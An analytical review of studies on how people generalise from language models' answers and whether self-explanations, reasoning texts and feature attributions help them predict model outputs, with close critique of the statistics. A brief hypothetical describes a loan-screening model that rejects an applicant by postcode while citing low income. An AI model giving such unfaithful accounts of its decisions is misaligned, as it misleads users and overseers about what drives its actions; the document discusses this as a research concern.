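Most people who use a language model ask it a few questions, judge the answers, and decide from those what else it can do, without ever seeing feature weights or a saliency map. Someone who likes its summary of a meeting may go on to let it answer clients' emails. These users are predicting whether the model will be right, not which output it will give. But anyone who knows the correct answer and expects the model to give it has also predicted its output, so these expectations matter for prediction tests too.

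### One answer, then another question

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from one answer. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. They didn't know which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections for language models, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

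With random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimate. The researchers wanted more examples of change, so they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would cause it. They then collected 18,972 examples, mostly using pairs that BERT rated as likely to cause a change. Changes of belief are therefore more common in these data than they would be for random pairs.

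BERT predicted fairly well which answers would change people's beliefs, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81 on 492 test pairs. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a random pair that changed beliefs higher than a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A simple formula that used only whether the observed answer was right reached 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, reached 0.64.

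BERT would probably do worse on ordinary pairs, because the test pairs were easier to predict. Two-thirds came from the 1 per cent of pairs that the selection method rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1 per cent it rated least likely. Beliefs changed on 43 per cent of the test pairs. If all of those were in the highly rated group, predicting from the group alone would give an AUC of 0.79.

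In the survey data, people changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs showed the same tendency, with an average chance of a change of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This needn't be a bias, because someone who already expects a right answer learns little from seeing one. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. BERT's predictions suggest that people who see a model get a basic question about colours right will rarely think better of its chemistry, but are more likely to revise their view if it gets that question wrong.

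### A model with a gap in its calculus

When people generalise wrongly from a model's answers, a better model can be less useful to them than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user of the weaker model correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, and uses it only for that. A user of the stronger model concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it cannot do.

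Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model answers 100 and gets them all right. The stronger model answers 300 and gets 200 right, or 67 per cent, although it is at least as good on every question.

Compared with the weaker model, the stronger one gives its user 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. The user is therefore worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is plausible for medical advice but less so for a pub quiz.

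Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question that another does, as long as the better model makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets at least one answer right. They imagine a user who gives the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. Real users are unlikely to choose that badly, so experiments are needed to find out how often such reversals happen.

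### Do larger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues claim that reversals do happen with real models when mistakes are costly. They scored eight models by how well people's expectations would fit them. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, after seeing its answer to another question. Let y be 1 if the model is in fact right and 0 if it is wrong. Each case earns

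score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

They divide the total by the highest possible total, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to the model's mistakes. It represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
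|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best at 50 and 90 per cent and worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

The gap of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca is weak evidence of a real difference. The scores come from 500 pairs of questions and are given without margins of error. At the 99 per cent threshold, they depend almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. If GPT-4 got 100 wrong, and beliefs about those had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its score would have a standard error of about 0.01. Under another scoring rule the researchers tried, GPT-4 is again the worst at 99 per cent but the best at 95 per cent.

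The beliefs in this test are also estimates. Where BERT predicted that people's belief would not change, the researchers kept the starting belief. Otherwise, they adjusted it using the average belief people reported after seeing right or wrong answers. This works against accurate models, because people mostly see right answers from them, which raises the estimated belief in their other answers, including the wrong ones.

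The score at 99 per cent is roughly the average doubt people have about the answers that turn out to be wrong, so it doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes either. A score of 0.379 means that people are about 62 per cent confident in those answers, and 0.392 means about 61 per cent. GPT-4's users would be very slightly more confident in each wrong answer but would see fewer of them. A user who insists on being 99 per cent sure wouldn't rely on an answer they were only 62 per cent sure of.

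GPT-4's good score at 50 per cent doesn't show that people understood it better. Someone who was 62 per cent confident in every answer would score 0.57 with any model that was right 80 per cent of the time. The results are consistent with people being about equally poor at predicting the mistakes of small and large models. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

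### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people think one AI answer bears on another because they judge an AI as they would judge a student, assuming that it has a general level of ability and that the problems people find hard are hard for it too. They therefore take a failure on an easy problem as a sign of low ability, and a success on a hard one as a sign of high ability.

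Take invented numbers. A person thinks that an able model gets 99 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones right, while a weak model gets 90 and 30 per cent. At first they consider both kinds of model equally likely. One observed answer changes their beliefs like this:

| What the person sees | Belief that the model is able | Expected chance of success on a new hard problem |
|---|---|---|
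| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% |
| Easy problem right | 52% | 56% |
| Hard problem right | 73% | 66% |
| Easy problem wrong | 9% | 35% |
| Hard problem wrong | 22% | 41% |

These conclusions would be sensible about a student, but they are mistaken about a machine if the problems that people find hard are no harder for it than other problems.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent of the problems right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but it missed many problems that people found easy.

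Next, 911 people each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. On average they gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. Their confidence fell by 0.32 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's accuracy as uncorrelated with difficulty. Their figures are also consistent with a gentle decline of about 0.1 percentage points per point of difficulty, with a standard error of about the same size. Even so, people probably expected too steep a decline.

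Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their confidence fell about twice as steeply as for ChatGPT. This may only be because people thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Among the tenth of this group who were most optimistic about the other person, confidence fell by 0.35 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This suggests that people treated ChatGPT like a very good mathematics student.

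Participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and could revise their estimates. The results followed the pattern in the table. A success raised confidence roughly 13 points more if the observed problem was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. A failure on a hard problem lowered confidence about 5 points less than a failure on an easy one.

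This may also explain why, in the earlier experiment with photographs, people expected an image classifier to be right more often about familiar categories. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) makes the related suggestion that people may be more forgiving when a system misses someone in poor light or far from the camera than when it misses someone who is easy to see.

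A small test by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people are better at using answers they have seen to predict a person's next answer than a language model's. The test used 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and simple logic. The researchers told participants that the answers came from either a person or an AI, but not which. When participants were more confident that the next answer would be right, human test-takers were more often right. This link was less clear for language models.

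### Bizarre mistakes

Some mistakes are bizarre no matter how hard the question is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such mistakes using Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a library of answers checked by humans. Sometimes it picks the answer to a different question. When asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

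In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey and then two useless ones. Some participants saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and others saw bizarre ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent more after the bizarre mistakes than after the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen bizarre mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen understandable mistakes. Few people went on to use Dewey, about 6 in the bizarre-mistake group and 15 in the other.

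Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people drew too strong a conclusion, because Dewey measures the similarity of texts in its own way and most of its answers are good. Their argument is reasonable, but a bizarre match could still indicate that the matching is generally poor. To settle this, one would have to check whether bizarre mistakes go together with more mistakes overall.

### One ability or several?

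Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied how people use a model's performance on one topic to judge its ability on another. They gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the people. Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after every set.

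Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a score by the difference between two hidden quantities:

expected performance = ability − difficulty.

A statistical model in which people attribute a separate ability for each of four topics to an AI or another person predicted their later estimates better than one with a single overall ability, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's four abilities to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. The true correlations were similar for AIs and people.

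For example, people assigned one of the less accurate AIs at first overestimated its accuracy overall but underestimated it in mathematics and video games. When they saw its poor scores, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including the two where their estimates were already too low.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which one answer rarely changed beliefs about an unrelated question. The results may differ because a score of 4 out of 12 is much stronger evidence about general ability than a single answer about a sitcom. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people may see mathematics and physics, for example, as more closely related abilities than mathematics and literature.

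### Does feedback correct these expectations?

In the trivia experiment, feedback corrected people's estimates of the AI's overall ability better than their estimates of its strengths and weaknesses. Most of the change came in the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points above. Their estimates for individual topics also stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

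Feedback may have weakened people's assumption that an AI finds the same things hard as they do. For people who got no feedback, Kelly and colleagues predicted estimates of the AI's scores slightly better by assuming that people expected the AI to struggle with the same sets they did. For people who got feedback, assuming that they judged difficulty for the AI separately worked slightly better. Both differences are small, so this is only weak evidence.

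Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more direct practice by having them decide 60 times whether a person or an AI should solve a mathematics problem. After each decision, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded. Human solvers got 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

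Someone who believes that performance depends on a single ability will reason that an AI that beats people on hard problems must be more able, and so should beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who fully accepts this reasoning will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, however much feedback they get.

Some participants seem to have reasoned this way. When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing, 34 per cent of 59 people gave it all the problems. When the instructions described it as a "black box", 15 per cent of 58 people did. With the human-like presentation, 55 per cent made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent with the black box (p = 0.046). An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but it did not find that more made the best choice. Many participants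 in that round had misjudged which problems people find hard.

More than half of the participants found the best choice even with the human-like AI, which suggests that practice with feedback can work. But the experiment had no group without practice, so it can't show how much the practice helped. Participants who gave every problem to the AI may also not have noticed their mistake, because this choice would get 13.2 of the 20 problems right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

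People learn less about AI from everyday use than participants do in these experiments, because users often don't find out whether an answer was right. A study by He and colleagues likewise found no sign that frequent users of generative AI were less prone to self-projection in economic choices.

The models in the trivia and mathematics experiments are also long out of date. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that their model was already old, but they cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which newer systems also failed at things that people find easy. With a more accurate model, a user who always predicts a right answer will usually be correct, but will see fewer mistakes to learn from. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, a user who checks 20 answers has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

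Another approach is to change the model instead of its users. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that training could penalise a mistake more heavily if people draw strong conclusions from it. A model trained this way might make fewer mistakes on easy questions, and people's expectations would then fit it better. But if it only replaced bizarre mistakes with reasonable-looking ones, it could gain people's trust without becoming more accurate.

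## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

Self-explanations are written in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to decode colours or add up weights. A prediction based on a self-explanation can still be wrong, either because the text doesn't reflect what drove the model's answer or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an applicant because of their postcode but gives low income as the reason. A reader has no way of knowing that this explanation is unfaithful. If they believe it, they will wrongly predict that the model would accept the same applicant with a higher salary.

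Now suppose the model refuses someone because she has had three employers this year, and its explanation faithfully gives that reason. A reader infers too much from it, concluding that unstable work counts against applicants, and predicts that the model will refuse a freelance designer too. But the model only counts employers, and the designer has none, so the model accepts her.

### Checking the text against the model

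*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) takes self-explanations that make checkable claims, such as which parts of the input mattered, and tests those claims on the same model. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper argues there is no reason to put more trust in free-form explanations, which these checks can't test.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) shares these doubts about self-explanations but also questions the tests. A language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so one mismatch between an explanation and an answer proves little. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate.

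### Which sentence made the difference?

A reasoning text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in the text influenced later ones.

They measured influence by deletion. They removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. Let q be the problem, and let M(…) be the next sentence the model writes after a given text. Then sentence c influences a later sentence t if

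M(q, all sentences before t) and M(q, all sentences before t except c)

differ in meaning. The model always chose the most probable next word, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. A second language model rated how similar the two versions were on a ten-point scale. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

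DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the reasoning texts while solving 15 school mathematics problems. Each test question showed a text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the distance, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have continued with "So first, maybe I should find".

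Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for the best scorers. Overall, participants got 29.0 per cent right, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The best participant got 48 per cent. People with a scientific background or experience of reasoning texts did no better, and neither did people who took longer over a question.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of those questions (40 per cent). The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure. Ten correct out of 25 is weak evidence that the majority did better than chance, since guessing would do at least as well about 7 per cent of the time.

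People scored 37.8 per cent on the texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent on those from Qwen3. The statistical analysis allows for differences between participants but not between questions, and each model supplied only about half of the questions. Because people tended to choose the same options, a few unusual questions could have greatly changed either score, as well as the four-point margin by which people beat chance overall.

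### Should readers have known?

The deletion test measures a real effect on the model, but it isn't clear that a sensible reader should infer that effect from the text. Facts in these texts usually appear more than once. For example, the length of James's sprints is in the problem itself, so the model can still use it after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. The sentence then appears to have had no influence, although the fact in it was essential.

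Another problem is to find how many sheep three cities have together. The target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Most people picked the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The calculation needs both facts, and the text contains each of them more than once. The meaning of the sentences doesn't show which copy the model depended on.

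The test also leaves out the most obvious candidate, the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if the researchers deleted it.

Some of the effects may also be fragile. When two continuations are almost equally probable, deleting a harmless phrase can change which one ranks higher. In a problem about the price of glasses, the model checked its work by writing "Wait, is that right?" Without the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," it would have gone straight to the total. A reader could hardly have guessed this, and it is unclear what a correct guess would have taught them about the model.

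Levy and colleagues could reply that this is their point. Their instructions explained the deletion clearly, the hint showed its result, and people still couldn't find the cause. If a reasoning text were a transparent record of the computation, the influences within it would match its meaning. The experiment is good evidence that the influence of one sentence on another often doesn't.

Levy and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that people misunderstand why a model gave its final answer, because they didn't measure how deletions affected that answer or ask participants to predict it. Both models solved all 15 problems correctly, so a participant who could do the arithmetic could have predicted every answer and still failed the test completely.

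### Predicting the answer to another question

Counterfactual prediction is closer to what a user needs, since it tests whether people can predict what the model will answer next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced this test for free-form self-explanations in 2023. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it also answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there, when a reader of the explanation would expect it to answer that it is.

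Language models wrote the follow-up questions. For yes/no general-knowledge questions, online workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, using common sense to fill any gaps in the explanation. About 59 per cent of the follow-ups had an implied answer, and only these were counted. The workers' expectations matched the model's answers in 77 to 84 per cent of these cases, depending on the model and the type of explanation. In a second task, the model chose the better of two replies to an online post. GPT-4 made the judgments instead of workers, and its expectations matched the model's choices in 85 to 93 per cent of cases.

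Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these scores have no baseline. The models answered 76 per cent of the original general-knowledge questions correctly, so a person who always predicted the correct answer might have scored nearly as well on follow-ups of similar difficulty.

The workers do seem to have used the explanations, because when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, the match between the workers' predictions and the model's answers fell from 83 to 38 per cent. But people could not tell which explanations would help them predict the model. How convincing they found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how accurate their predictions were.

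Open-ended tasks make prediction harder, because nobody can foresee the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore divided each explanation into separate points and looked for those points in the model's next output. For example, if the model explained that a news summary should include quotations, its summary of another article with quotations should include some too.

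GPT-4 Turbo's next summary contained 81 to 89 per cent of the expected points, and its medical advice contained 51 to 59 per cent. The students who made these comparisons could see the output, so they checked predictions that followed from the explanation rather than making their own. Again, there was no score without explanations to compare with.

That missing score matters most for the summaries, where the results look best. The researchers had told the model to keep those explanations general and not to reveal the article's topic. An explanation such as "Include the key event" fits nearly any competent summary, so a reader would expect it without being told. The medical explanations were more specific, and small changes in a patient's description can rightly change the advice. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine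 supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it.

### People with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth made the missing comparison between predictions with and without explanations. They recruited 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. In the first phase, the volunteers saw an original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

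The study also varied the follow-up questions. Language models wrote three sets, and the researchers designed four more using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people take a sentence to mean. The first of these four replaced a word, so a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car became one about a sports car. The second changed a quantity, so "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?" The third added background facts, and the fourth changed an assumption behind the question, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

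| Follow-up question | Match rate without explanation | Match rate with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points could easily be due to chance. The type of follow-up question made far more difference than the explanation. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise could come from practice, since the volunteers always saw the explanations second, but they clearly felt much better informed than their predictions justified.

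The volunteers' written reasons suggest that the explanations helped when they contained a rule or fact that applied directly to the follow-up. For example, a volunteer who read that some American pupils qualify for free school lunches could use that to answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original, most people had already predicted that the answer would stay the same. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had to guess.

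Sometimes the explanation misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would also classify police work as dangerous. The reader of the loan decision made the same kind of reasonable inference.

### The same test with software

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions on a larger set of questions. The explanations raised the weaker predictor's score by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people.

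Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The software could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but people always had to choose. On follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, the weaker predictor scored 36 per cent without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and 66 per cent with them. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 44 to 77 per cent, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only from 81 to 85 per cent.

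A fairer comparison would make the software guess every time. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored

without explanations: 0.358 + 0.558 × 0.5 = 0.64

with explanations: 0.659 + 0.228 × 0.5 = 0.77

There would still be a gain, of about 14 points instead of 30, whereas people's match rate on follow-ups by GPT-3.5 fell by two points.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports better predictions with explanations for much newer models, again with software as the predictor. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks use short descriptions of people. For example, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease from their age, type of chest pain and test results. Five smaller or cheaper language models then predicted the model's answer for another real case from the same data that differed in one or two features.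 They did this with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, has made a third of the possible improvement. The actual improvements ranged from 11 to 37 per cent of what was possible. If the same models had the highest and lowest values on both measures, the predictors' accuracy without explanations was about 65 to 70 per cent.

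The gains were largest for diagnosing diabetes (43 per cent of the possible improvement) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent). In one dilemma, a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle implied driving straight on.

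In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading. The rate was highest for small models and around 7 per cent for leading ones.

A prediction can fail even when the explanation is good, because some models answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, it would achieve 78 per cent of the possible improvement, while the explanations achieved 36 per cent. Inconsistent answers, which *From Plausible to Actionable* warns about, therefore explain part of the shortfall but not most of it.

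### Step-by-step reasoning or highlighted evidence?

A self-explanation might help a predictor less than a feature attribution would. Hong and Roth compared the two in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* by turning attributions into words. They used an attribution method to find the sentences or single words of a passage that most influenced a model's answer, then listed these in a fixed template. In another version, a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently.

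Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. No people took part. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's second answer, and the paper's main results are gains over its score without explanations, in percentage points of exactly matching answers:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
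| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin, and justifications written after the answer did worse than a plain statement of the most influential sentence. This is surprising because neither *Do Models Explain Themselves?* nor the study with volunteers found step-by-step explanations clearly better than later justifications.

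The shared passage may be the reason. A model that reasons step by step about a passage often reports what is in it, which can also help people predict its answer to the second question. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning text for the first question stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini had guessed a date before seeing this text, but correctly predicted afterward that the model would give no answer. This comes close to leakage, even though the text explained the answer to a different question.

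### Why do people gain less than software?

Much of the help these explanations provide extends to predicting other models. When GPT-5-mini was given Llama's step-by-step reasoning, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a similar comparison, replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations were better in all five families, which the paper takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

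An explanation can therefore help by supplying knowledge about the task, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease or what a passage leaves out. A predictor that already has this knowledge gains less, which may be why the explanations helped the stronger of Hong and Roth's two software predictors only half as much as the weaker one. People who answer everyday questions about school lunches or dangerous jobs also already know most of what the explanation contains. They don't know where the model will depart from common sense, and the explanations seem to contain little information about that.

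The positive results also come from tasks where an explanation is easier to apply to new cases. If the explanation for one patient is a rule based on age and type of chest pain, people can apply that rule to the next patient, who also has an age and a type of chest pain. The answer to a follow-up question that changes an assumption may depend on something that wasn't in the explanation.

People may also make worse use of explanations than software does. The studies can't rule this out, because none of them had people predict answers about patient records or shared passages, where the software gained most. The volunteers read explanations only from GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their small gain may not hold for explanations from current models.

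## Do these biases change which explanation method looks best?

If readers start from their own answer, a comparison of two explanation methods can depend on how often the model gives the same answer. Yang and colleagues expected saliency maps to help most where projection misleads people. In their experiment, maps changed the match rate by +0.14 on the classifier's errors and −0.03 on its correct answers. Suppose a second method adds 0.05 on errors and changes nothing on correct answers (invented figures). Each method's overall effect is the average of its two changes, weighted by how often the model is wrong and right. If the model is right half the time, the overall effect is +0.055 for the maps and +0.025 for the second method. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the effects are −0.013 and +0.005. With the same methods and readers, the ranking reverses once the model is right more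 than 75 per cent of the time.

González and colleagues looked for a reversal of this kind by testing two explanation methods on a model that usually agrees with people and on one that usually doesn't.

### A strong model and an odd one

Both models answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The strong model gets about 75 per cent of the test questions right. The researchers trained the odd model to find the last word of the question and select its first appearance in the passage. For example, one question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The right answer is the 9th century, but the odd model selects "recorded". The odd model gets about 15 per cent of the questions right.

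The two explanation methods are gradients and integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly, which can miss an important word. Suppose a score rises in step with some quantity x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though the score would be 0 without x. Integrated gradients instead follow x from a blank starting point to its real value:

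attribution = (x − starting value) × average gradient along the way.

From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

González and colleagues highlighted the ten words that scored highest for the start and end of the model's answer. They recruited 123 online workers, who each answered 35 questions about one model, with one kind of explanation or none. Participants marked the words they expected the model to select, then saw its answer. Some groups read passages with a distractor, a sentence added to fool a model but not a person.

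The table shows how often people gave the model's answer and how often they gave the true one. It excludes each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

| Model and passages | Model's answer: no explanation | Integrated gradients | Gradients | True answer: no explanation | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, original | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
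| Strong, distractors | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Odd, original | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Odd, distractors | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Without explanations, people correctly predicted the odd model's answer on 16 per cent of the original passages and gave the true answer on 48 per cent. They saw the model's answer after every question, but most apparently never worked out its rule. Both kinds of explanation helped a lot. Integrated gradients worked better for the strong model, but gradients worked better for the odd one, so a researcher who tested only the strong model would have picked the worse method for the odd one.

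Distractors made the strong model much harder to predict. People who saw gradients gave the true answer more often than the model's answer, and they did not match the model significantly more often than people did without explanations. González and colleagues take this as a sign that these people still relied on their own beliefs.

### Does the reversal survive a closer look?

The reversal appears only after the researchers drop the first 15 questions. Their appendix gives the scores for all 35, and there gradients lead on both models:

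| Model and passages | Gradients' lead, all questions | Gradients' lead, first 15 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, original | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Strong, distractors | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Odd, original | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| Odd, distractors | +0.27 | +0.09 |

González and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing that people with explanations improved at around 15 questions. They suggest that integrated gradients take longer to learn, and the scores are consistent with this. Judging from the two sets of figures, people with integrated gradients matched the strong model on roughly 54 per cent of the first 15 questions and 84 per cent of the rest, while people with gradients went from about 86 to 79 per cent. Dropping the early questions therefore favours integrated gradients. That is reasonable for comparing experienced readers, but someone who will see only a few explanations would do better with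 gradients on either model.

On the original passages, gradients' lead is larger for the odd model than for the strong one, whether or not the first 15 questions are counted. The difference is 0.19 with them and 0.16 without them.

The samples are small, though. Each question had about three answers per condition, and fewer than two on average after the cut. Each score comes from about ten people. If people in the same group differed in their true match rates by a standard deviation of 20 points, the 0.16 would have a standard error of about 0.14. González and colleagues report gradients' lead of 0.11 on the odd model as significant, but their test uses the average score for each question and doesn't account for the same person answering many questions. They don't report integrated gradients' lead of 0.05 on the strong model as significant.

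The odd model makes this problem worse, because anyone who discovers its rule can predict nearly every answer. Judging from the figures, people with integrated gradients matched it on only about 2 per cent of the first 15 questions and 58 per cent of the later ones. Perhaps six people in ten had found the rule by then, compared with seven in ten of those who saw gradients. In that case, one person accounts for the gap between the methods. The groups may also have differed in effort, since people with integrated gradients spent 17 seconds on each question about the odd model and people with gradients spent 33.

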